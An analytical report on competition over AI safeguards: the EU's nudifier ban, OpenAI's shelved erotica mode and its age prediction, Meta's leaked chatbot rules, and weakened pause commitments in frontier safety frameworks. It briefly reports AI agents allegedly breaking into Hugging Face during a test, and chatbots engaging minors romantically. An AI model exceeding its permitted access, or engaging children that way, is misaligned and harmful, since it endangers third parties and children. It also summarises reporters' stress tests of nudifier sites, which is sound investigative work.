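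The lawsuits accuse xAI of something close to the first move in a race to the bottom. No court has tested the claim. Internal documents that emerge in the litigation could eventually show whether xAI loosened its safeguards on purpose and what it gained. Outside researchers can only guess at both from download figures.

The states' argument that xAI ignored industry standards also depends on the stricter companies, whose filters and tests help show what a careful company would have done. If courts accept that reasoning, a permissive company becomes easier to sue whenever its competitors improve their safeguards.

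### What the EU has banned

The EU went further and wrote such safeguards into law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to prohibit certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell or launch a system in the EU if it fits either of two descriptions.

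The prohibition applies to systems intended to make such material, like the "nudifier" sites that advertise undressing. It can also apply to general products like Grok and ChatGPT, but only if they meet several conditions. The forbidden output must be reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, so a single freak result does not count. A user must be able to get it without significant technical modification of the system. The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse.

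A hypothetical small company in Lyon sells a photo editor to clothing shops. The company doesn't intend it to produce nudes, but a tester uploads a picture of a woman in a coat, types "remove her clothes" and gets a realistic nude nine times out of ten. The result is foreseeable and reproducible, and the tester did nothing technical to get it. The company may not offer the editor in the EU until it has a working safeguard, such as a filter that reliably stops these requests and that the company repairs when users find a way round it. If a customer copied the model and retrained it to draw nudes, that would be a significant technical modification, so it would not by itself make the company's product illegal.

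The law's recitals, which explain its purpose, list possible safeguards that closely match the layers OpenAI already described for its image tool. Before December, a competitor could omit those layers to save money or please users without breaking the AI Act. It must now prevent the same images, but it can choose any adequate means of doing so.

The law treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If a strict company develops an inexpensive filter that halves the number of nudes that get through, a permissive rival that keeps its old filter may eventually fall short of a standard it used to meet. Competition would then raise the minimum, although a small company could use the word "reasonable" to argue that it can't afford everything OpenAI can.

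The ban covers less than its nickname suggests, as some invented examples show.

| What the system produces | Does the ban on intimate material cover it? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude of a colleague, made from an office photograph without her consent | Yes |
| The same colleague in a bikini | Not if her intimate parts, which include exposed buttocks, stay covered |
| A nude of a model who explicitly agreed to it | No |
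| A nude of a person who does not exist | No |
| A cartoonish nude of a politician | No |
| A brighter version of a nude photograph that already existed | No |

Pictures of people in bikinis or underwear made up much of what Grok posted around New Year, and a system that produced only those pictures might comply with the ban that followed. The pictures could still break privacy or criminal law. SpaceXSI's own policy is stricter than the ban on this point, because it forbids "undressing" real people in broader terms.

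The ban closes the gap that hampered Ofcom because it applies to the tool itself, whether Grok posts the nude under the colleague's photograph or delivers it privately in an app. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office alone supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms and systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Grok on X falls into the first category and Grok's own app into the second, so the AI Office would supervise both.

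The prohibition applies to people who use the tools only if they use them to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes private, non-professional activity, so criminal law has to deal with a man at home who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photo. In England and Wales, creating or requesting such an image became an offence on 6 February. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) has since given police guidance on further offences for making or supplying the tools.

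### Whether Grok produced the new law

The timing suggests that the Grok scandal helped bring about the EU's ban on nudifiers. When the European Commission proposed its "digital omnibus" of changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, the package contained no such ban. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the idea came from several political groups in the European Parliament and several national governments. On 7 May 2026, four months after the height of the scandal, the Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* announced a deal that included the ban.

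But Grok was not the only reason. The recitals on the ban refer to the spread of "nudification" applications without naming Grok, and Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, also spoke of apps that humiliate women. British ministers were also considering rules for chatbots before the surge. Ofcom cites evidence on this that the technology secretary gave to a parliamentary committee on 3 December 2025. The scandal probably sped up laws that already had supporters.

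The ban also passed in a bill that mostly relaxed the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release lists the delay first, which postpones obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Public anger over the images led to one specific prohibition, but lawmakers were easing the burden on AI companies in general, so the vote does not mark a turn towards strictness.

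If scandals lead to laws and those laws lead to better safeguards, companies can be expected to tighten their safeguards close to the deadline. The only evidence of this is weak. SpaceXSI's clause on nudifying real people first appeared in ConductAtlas's records four days after the Regulation, which is dated 8 July 2026. The clause may be older than that, and it binds the company's users rather than the company.

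The ban will also make future evidence harder to interpret, because a company that refuses European users' requests to undress people in photos may now simply be obeying the law.

### Enforce the old rules first?

Vergnolle doubts that another prohibition was the best way forward. She argues that Europe already had rules that should have prevented the Grok scandal and has yet to enforce them with real consequences. The DSA required X to look for risks before launching a feature, but X left Grok out of its reports. The case also concerns child abuse material, which is the most clearly illegal kind of content. The American government is pressing the Commission to enforce the DSA less, and a new article in another law does not change that. If the Commission can't act firmly in this case under that pressure, she sees little hope that it will act on harder subjects such as disinformation.

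In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that "removing content after the harm is done" was not nearly enough, and that the AI Act bans the tools themselves. This is a little unfair to the DSA, whose risk assessments are also meant to prevent harm. Her argument is stronger on coverage, because the DSA's heaviest duties start at about 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the sites built for undressing people are far smaller.

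Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten most-visited nudifier sites drew 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. Even combined, they would be far below the DSA's threshold, so enforcing the old law against X would not have affected them.

The same article gives Vergnolle's objection some support. On the first morning of the ban, nine of the ten sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. To avoid abusing a real woman, the reporters uploaded a photorealistic picture of one who did not exist. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This doesn't prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman was invented. But the sites' main precaution appeared to be a checkbox or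 pop-up in which users confirm that they have consent. Under the law, systems built for this purpose need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, and the uploader's own confirmation hardly provides one.

After one day, it is too early to call the ban a failure. That day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep users away from nudification apps, which shows how the DSA can help enforce the ban. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Breaching the ban can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

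Those fines will probably deter SpaceX more than they deter the nudifier sites. SpaceX has a lot to lose as a listed company with offices, customers and a bank account in Europe, while a site with hidden owners can close and reopen under a new name. In the invented game between two companies, a penalty kept both strict only if a permissive company was likely enough to be caught. The ban may therefore work best at holding the large AI companies to a common minimum, and least well against businesses that exist to break it. Mantzarlis also found at least two sites that sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model.

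Vergnolle is right that the ban can't substitute for a decision on X, but the Commission's delay is less unusual than she implies. On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding against Meta in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. The Grok case was then ten months old. The Commission's delay on Grok is therefore easier to excuse, but the enforcement system looks worse, because image tools change several times in two and a half years.

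### Does official attention follow permissiveness?

xAI attracted more official action over sexual images than any stricter company, and its permissiveness is the obvious reason. Permissiveness is less reliable as an explanation for official action over other content, because regulators also respond to a company's size and to accidents.

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. Peers explains that designation depends on the number of users. It doesn't imply wrongdoing, and a company can't avoid it by refusing more requests. But it gives OpenAI the same duties as X to assess risks, pay for audits and give researchers access to data, with the same fines for failure.

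On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state accuses the company of endangering the public, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit concerns the agents' actions rather than what ChatGPT will write or draw. In January, the state had taken action against xAI, which has looser content rules than OpenAI, over its images.

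Meta's cases support the same conclusion. Ofcom opened its *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026) in October. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-made likenesses of public figures. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns a recommendation system that draws users into "rabbit holes". American inquiries into companion chatbots have also covered several large companies besides xAI.

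X was also under investigation before people used Grok to undress others in images, by the European Union since 2023 and by France since early 2025. Some of the attention it received in 2026 came from authorities that were already investigating it and had staff who knew the company. A small, unknown start-up with an equally permissive image tool would probably have drawn less attention, as the nudifier sites did for years.

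The regulatory response also affects companies other than the one that provoked it. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The EU ban applies to Google and OpenAI as well as SpaceX. A strict company may have little to change, but it still has to show that its safeguards are adequate, and it will share the burden of a rule that its most permissive rival did much to bring about.

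## Sexual and romantic chat at OpenAI and Meta

Adults in the United States and Europe can generally have a sexual conversation with a chatbot without breaking any law, so competition can loosen safeguards more here than on fake nude images of colleagues. xAI entered this market in July 2025 with a flirtatious companion character, Ani, and released "Spicy" mode a month later. OpenAI and Meta both compete with xAI for ordinary users, so if permissive companies lead their rivals to loosen safeguards, these two had good reason to do so.

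OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would offer erotica, but shelved the plan five months later. Meta's chatbots were flirting with users before xAI launched Ani, and Meta's internal rules allowed them to flirt with children until Reuters asked the company about it.

### Erotica for verified adults

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" from December. In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, he said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without them. When the mention of erotica drew more attention than he expected, Altman said it was just one example of giving adults more freedom and that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

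Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, wrote that the plan followed the example of rivals including xAI. The comparison is Nolan's, and Altman does not mention xAI in the remarks that Nolan and 404 Media quote. OpenAI's earlier rule changes also make xAI a less obvious cause. In February 2025, five months before Ani appeared, OpenAI released a revised version of its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, that permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts, as part of what the company called a move away from "AI paternalism". OpenAI told Nolan that the October plan built on the latest version of that document.

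OpenAI's customers were also asking for something like this. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many people found warm, with GPT-5. Some users complained that the change had taken away a friend or romantic partner, almost 6,000 people signed a petition, and OpenAI brought the old model back. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nolan that Altman's very public announcement might have been a signal to these users that OpenAI had heard them.

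Ji also saw a competitive motive, but mostly involving smaller competitors. She thought OpenAI might be trying to keep its users and attract others from specialised services such as Replika, a companion app. The investment firm Ark Invest estimated that adult-focused AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. OpenAI could have wanted a share of that growing market even if Musk had never released Ani.

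### Two delays and an indefinite hold

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, and on 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it with no release timeline. OpenAI confirmed the hold to the newspaper, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica.

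Even if OpenAI had launched its adult mode on time, it would have remained stricter than xAI. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a plan for a text-only mode, whereas xAI's "Spicy" mode produced nude pictures and videos.

Most of what is known about the decision comes from investigations by The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times, which other outlets then summarised. Some of the reasons the two newspapers gave for the decision are better supported than others.

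| Reported reason for the delays or the hold | Origin of the claim | Strength of the sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wants to research explicit chat and emotional attachment first | OpenAI's statement to the Financial Times | On the record |
| Other products had priority | OpenAI, in early March | On the record, but it explained the second delay and not the hold |
| Advisers feared emotional dependence and access by minors | The Wall Street Journal, on a meeting in January | Detailed, with an unnamed adviser's words |
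| Age checks made too many errors | Both newspapers | Two separate reports with different figures |
| Investors saw too little benefit for the risk | The Financial Times | Two unnamed people |
| Some staff doubted that it served OpenAI's mission | The Financial Times | Unnamed employees |

When OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI about the plan in January, the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". But OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead despite their concerns, so this warning alone can't have stopped the project.

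Futurism adds that Altman's promise reportedly surprised many employees and executives. He might have announced the feature before they knew about it because OpenAI was rushing to match a rival, or because he likes to post on X.

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers then found them hard to retrain. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that when the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. A company that accepts more of these failures can launch sooner, which gives it an advantage over a rival that wants to offer only lawful sexual content.

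The Next Web suggests that investors may have raised the decisive objection. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". In the invented game between companies A and B, a company benefited from loosening its safeguards because the customers it won were worth more to it than the trouble it caused itself. OpenAI's investors apparently expected the trouble to outweigh the gain. The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just told investors that these were among the main risks to its business.

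Erotica may also have been one of several consumer projects that OpenAI cut to concentrate on business customers, in which case the hold had less to do with sex than the headlines implied. In the same week, OpenAI announced the closure of Sora, its video app, and Disney dropped a planned $1 billion investment connected with it. Investors were more interested in a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding tools.

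The Grok scandal had peaked about eleven weeks earlier and may have influenced OpenAI's decision, but neither The Next Web nor Android Authority mentions it among the reasons.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, but most users would not have had to show identification. OpenAI planned to rely on age prediction, in which a model estimates from an account's behaviour whether its owner is under 18. The company began introducing the system in January 2026.

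OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the main signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and usage patterns over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the current help page, adds the general topics the user discusses. None of these signals proves a user's age on its own, since a new account that is active at four in the afternoon and asks about quadratic equations could belong to a 15-year-old or a tutor.

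ChatGPT applies the teenage restrictions if the model estimates that the user is under 18, or if there is too little information or the estimate is uncertain. An adult restricted by mistake can verify their age by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks ages. OpenAI then stops running predictions on the account. Without verification, the prediction can change, so a user who has had the adult version for months may be asked to prove that they are 18.

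The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-checking system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Engadget reports that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have put about 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

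The Financial Times's figure was an error rate of about 10% across users, according to The Next Web. That overall rate is much less informative about how often the system misclassifies children. If 100 million of a chatbot's billion users were teenagers, a system that classified everyone as an adult would be wrong about only 10% of users, but it would misclassify every teenager.

Errors about adults matter too. Suppose the system mistakes 12% of those 100 million teenagers for adults and 5% of the 900 million adults for minors. (The 5% is invented.) The results would be as follows.

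| Invented example | The system treats them as adults | The system treats them as under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million teenagers | 12 million | 88 million |
| 900 million adults | 855 million | 45 million |

About a third of the people in the teenage version would be adults, even though the system classified 95% of adults correctly. If OpenAI adjusted the system to classify more users as teenagers, it might miss only 3% of teenagers but misclassify 15% of adults. Then 3 million teenagers would get the adult version, while the teenage version, with its restrictions meant for children, would have 135 million adults and 97 million teenagers.

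An adult wrongly placed in the version for teenagers loses little when asking about homework or recipes. Mistakes about age are more serious with erotica, because a teenager mistaken for an adult gets explicit material, and an adult mistaken for a teenager has to send a selfie to a stranger to get what they are paying for. OpenAI could have required identification from everyone who wanted the adult mode. This would have kept out far more minors, but many adults would rather not have their identity linked to the erotica they like, and smaller competitors might not have required identification.

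### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI did use age prediction in ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI automatically places people in this version if they give an age in that range or if its system predicts that they are under 18.

OpenAI's rules on romance for teenagers go beyond a ban on sexual content. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not engage in romantic roleplay, use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. xAI had told its companion Ani to expect adoration and be extremely jealous, which is close to the behavior OpenAI prohibits with teenagers. Allison Mishkin, who leads OpenAI's work on child development, told the Associated Press that her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the model.

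Much of the product is designed for homework. Study Mode guides students through a problem with questions instead of giving the answer, and ChatGPT can direct students to it if they seem to be avoiding the work. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and receive warnings in a few high-risk situations. Both parent and child have to agree to the link, so even the teenagers who most need supervision can decline it.

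In *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Ortutay (2026) compares the automatic placement to Meta's teen accounts on Instagram, which also restrict content and messages by default. Protective features can spread between competitors just as permissive ones can, although the resemblance does not establish that OpenAI copied Meta.

*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported in October that Common Sense Media had found the guardrails did not work as promised. The stricter rules are therefore better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than of the protection teenagers received.

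### What OpenAI's under-18 scores measure

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI began publishing test results for teenagers, starting with *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the Sol and Luna models released on 6 August. The company took some of the hardest examples from real use, including attempts to manipulate the model, and scored how well the answers met its standards for under-18s, with 1 as a perfect score.

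| Under-18 test | Earlier model (June version of GPT-5.5 Instant) | New Sol model | New Luna model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |

Luna is the smaller of the two August models. If its score on sexual content is the share of acceptable answers, it still answered unacceptably in about 16 of every 1,000 of these difficult conversations. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because OpenAI chose cases that its earlier models had handled badly. The score on emotional reliance, which is closer to what worried the advisers, did not improve.

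The card is unclear about whether anything changed. It mentions gains on sexual content and age-restricted goods, then reports no statistically significant differences from the earlier models. But the score for eating disorders rose by about 17 points out of 100, which by a simple test would be insignificant only if each model had faced about 50 prompts or fewer. Either the test sets were very small or OpenAI worded its statement about significance carelessly, and in both cases small changes in these scores mean little.

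OpenAI ran the tests for all users on the model alone, without the filters that surround it in ChatGPT. On disallowed sexual content, Sol scored 0.914, significantly worse than the 0.970 of the model it replaced. Sol was therefore looser than its predecessor, five months after OpenAI shelved the adult mode. ChatGPT itself may not have begun to allow more erotica, because OpenAI also runs a separate filter meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users of any age.

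Comparisons with the next generation need the same caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, replaces the August card's section "Disallowed Content for Users Under-18" with one called "Safe Completions for Users Under 18". OpenAI warned in August that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and test sets change. A lower score for the newer Luna would therefore be evidence of weaker safeguards only if OpenAI had run it and the older Luna through the same test. OpenAI says the larger GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

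### Meta's leaked rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. The document allowed romantic or sensual conversation with a child, and included sample answers in which a chatbot admired a child's looks. It prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these standards.

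The evidence about Meta is much firmer than the evidence about OpenAI's deliberations, because Reuters had the document and Meta confirmed that it was genuine. Meta called the passages on children erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It seems unlikely that several departments approved such specific examples by mistake. However, the standards only show what Meta would tolerate, not how often its chatbots flirted with children.

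US Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation of Meta the day after the story appeared. Later that month, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning them that they would answer for harm to children. In September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test, monitor and make money from companion chatbots. The commission can issue such orders without suspecting a company of breaking the law, so OpenAI's inclusion did not mean that it had done what Meta had.

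Meta tightened its limits in stages. At the end of August 2025 it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversation with teenagers and to avoid discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with them. It also said it would give teenagers access to fewer of the AI characters on its apps. In October it announced controls that would let parents block those characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to them altogether while it built a new version.

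### Permissiveness that companies advertise or hide

xAI advertised Ani and "Spicy" mode. Customers who wanted them knew where to go, and rivals knew exactly what they would have to match. Meta's rule on children could not attract anyone in this way, because the public had never heard of it. It could still have made the chatbots more engaging. A lonely 14-year-old does not need to read the content standards to notice that the chatbot flirts back.

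Competitors can't copy a rule they don't know about, so hidden permissive rules should put less pressure on them to loosen their own. But they can test each other's products, and might conclude that everyone was allowing more than they admitted. Altman and Zuckerberg would then each have a hidden reason to loosen their rules, and the evidence would appear only in leaks and lawsuits.

The two kinds also differ in how easily a company can withdraw them. Meta could disown its passages as an error and delete them within days, because no customer had signed up for them. xAI would have had to take away permissive features that subscribers had paid for. That may be one reason why xAI kept Ani through the summer of 2025 while Meta dropped its rule, though the more important reason is surely that Meta's rule concerned children.

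### Microsoft and Anthropic stayed out

Nine days after Altman's post, Mustafa Suleyman, who then led Microsoft's AI division, told a conference that Microsoft would not provide erotica and that other companies would build it. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors. The Next Web does not name the investors who objected to the adult mode, so nothing connects Suleyman's view with their objections.

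Anthropic's usage policy bans erotic chat, and Microsoft has also refused to offer it. Neither company gave up much by refusing, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and Microsoft's most valuable customers are offices that would not want an assistant that flirts. The refusals fit the prediction that companies with different customers can keep different safeguards for years, but they are weak evidence of what either company would do if its customers began to leave for a permissive rival.

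### Whether either company followed xAI

The first part of the four-part test is whether the permissive company gained. xAI won users and attention, but the best evidence that adult content makes up much of Grok's traffic appeared in June 2026, after OpenAI had made and abandoned its plan. In October 2025, OpenAI could see a growing market for companion apps in general.

OpenAI then loosened its restrictions much less than it had promised. It relaxed its written rules in February 2025, too early to be a response to Ani, and never launched the adult mode, which might have been one. Its chief executive's promise still shows that OpenAI was willing to compete for this market, and ChatGPT might well have been writing erotica by Christmas if the engineering had gone better.

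The evidence that xAI was the reason is the timing and Nolan's comparison. Several other causes weaken this explanation: complaints about GPT-4o, demand for companion apps, and a dislike of "paternalism" that OpenAI had already put in writing. The case fails the third and fourth conditions and meets the second only as an intention.

OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with erotica for adults is better evidence against a race than its restrictions for teenagers, because no law required it. OpenAI would probably have had to tighten its rules for teenagers whatever xAI did. According to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, California's governor signed a package of bills in October 2025 that required chatbot companies to add safeguards for teenage users. The lawsuits over users' deaths also put pressure on OpenAI to tighten those rules.

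xAI's companions cannot have caused Meta's chatbots to engage in sexual roleplay. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025, three months before xAI launched Ani, that Meta's chatbots would do so even with users who said they were minors.

Competition in general may have lowered Meta's standards. According to the same report, Zuckerberg pressed his staff to loosen the chatbots' limits to make them more engaging, and said that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the account is right, Meta lowered its standards because it feared losing a new market, which is the motive described by the theory of a race to the bottom. But Snapchat and TikTok, the rivals he named, had beaten Meta to young users without relying on erotica.

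Meta then tightened its rules for teenagers while xAI was still selling Ani. Those limits came after a scandal and under official pressure, and they did not cover adults, so they don't establish how Meta would respond if a permissive rival began to take its adult users.

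## Promises to pause development and how they changed

Companies seldom admit that they loosened a safeguard because of a rival. Promises to pause development are an exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to competitors in the safety frameworks that contain these promises. The frameworks deal with catastrophes such as engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks, and have little to do with nude pictures or flirtatious chatbots. The promises are therefore evidence of how companies respond to competition, but they provide little evidence about content safeguards.

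A pause promise has a trigger, usually a dangerous capability that the company tests for, and an action, such as halting training or withholding the model until adequate precautions are ready. A company can weaken the promise by making the trigger harder to reach or by softening the action. It can also make the promise depend on what its rivals do.

### Earlier and later wording

The table compares the promises of the four companies that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised for retreating.

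| Company | Earlier promise | Later text | What lets the company relax | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model whose risk remains critical despite safeguards | April 2025: halt at Critical capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Such a release raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
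| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safety procedures fall behind | February 2026: delay only in two situations, both defined by what rivals are doing | Outside those situations, the policy requires no pause | One company can't control the total risk; competition; weak regulation |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put work on hold, or take other steps, if safeguards are not ready | February 2025: adopting the framework's measures may depend on other developers | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Some measures do little for society unless everyone applies them |
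| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe | 2026: a fuller framework, but a weaker pause pledge in the reviewers' judgement | Under the 2025 text, adequate safeguards, or a risk that is not unique to Meta's model | Unclear |

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards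 must achieve.

OpenAI's competitor clause lets it lower the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI wrote that it would stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

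The clause limits a race to weaken safeguards but doesn't rule one out. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, and OpenAI scores 8 when a rival releases a dangerous system that scores 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all end up just above 3. A new entrant that scored 1 would let them go lower. The least careful developer would therefore set the minimum for everyone. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent most of this decline, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

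The clause may also be hard to use, because OpenAI would have to establish how good a rival's safeguards are, and most developers publish too little for an outsider to do that. OpenAI must announce any use of the clause, and it does not seem to have announced any.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, and of a change more closely related to content safeguards, OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks. Fortune described this as replacing mandatory tests for disinformation risks with voluntary consideration. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address political manipulation through its behaviour specification, its ban on campaigning and its investigations of misuse. This explanation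 does not involve competitors, and OpenAI has kept the campaigning ban.

The same framework contains evidence that companies copy each other's precautions. OpenAI noted in the footnotes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's policy, and that it had drawn partly on Meta's framework when setting its criteria for which capabilities to track.

OpenAI has since published a separate document on how it complies with Californian and European law. In it, the company called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. A company can drop such practices without breaking the law.

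### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came closest to an unconditional promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the protections each required, and that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not provide them. PC Gamer quoted the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaces the company's safety procedures.

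Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, in force since July, has the same basic structure. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding measures are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

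For a model that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic itself plans to apply at least its current protections to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that developers across the industry go further and make a strong argument that the model won't make an attack with such a weapon significantly more likely, even if someone steals the model. The old policy required Anthropic to pause if it failed to meet the required standard, but the new one requires it to explain in a public report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

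Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations:

- It has a clear lead. Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Its competitors are careful. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

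A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that met neither test would not trigger either commitment, even if it could help make a new biological weapon.

The evidence required makes both commitments even less likely to apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom be able to show that no competitor is close. The second commitment requires Anthropic to show that all its competitors are careful, which could be impossible if even one of them is secretive.

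Another provision could raise standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, though it does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. Anthropic also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, if the risk already created by rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

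### Why Anthropic changed its policy

In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

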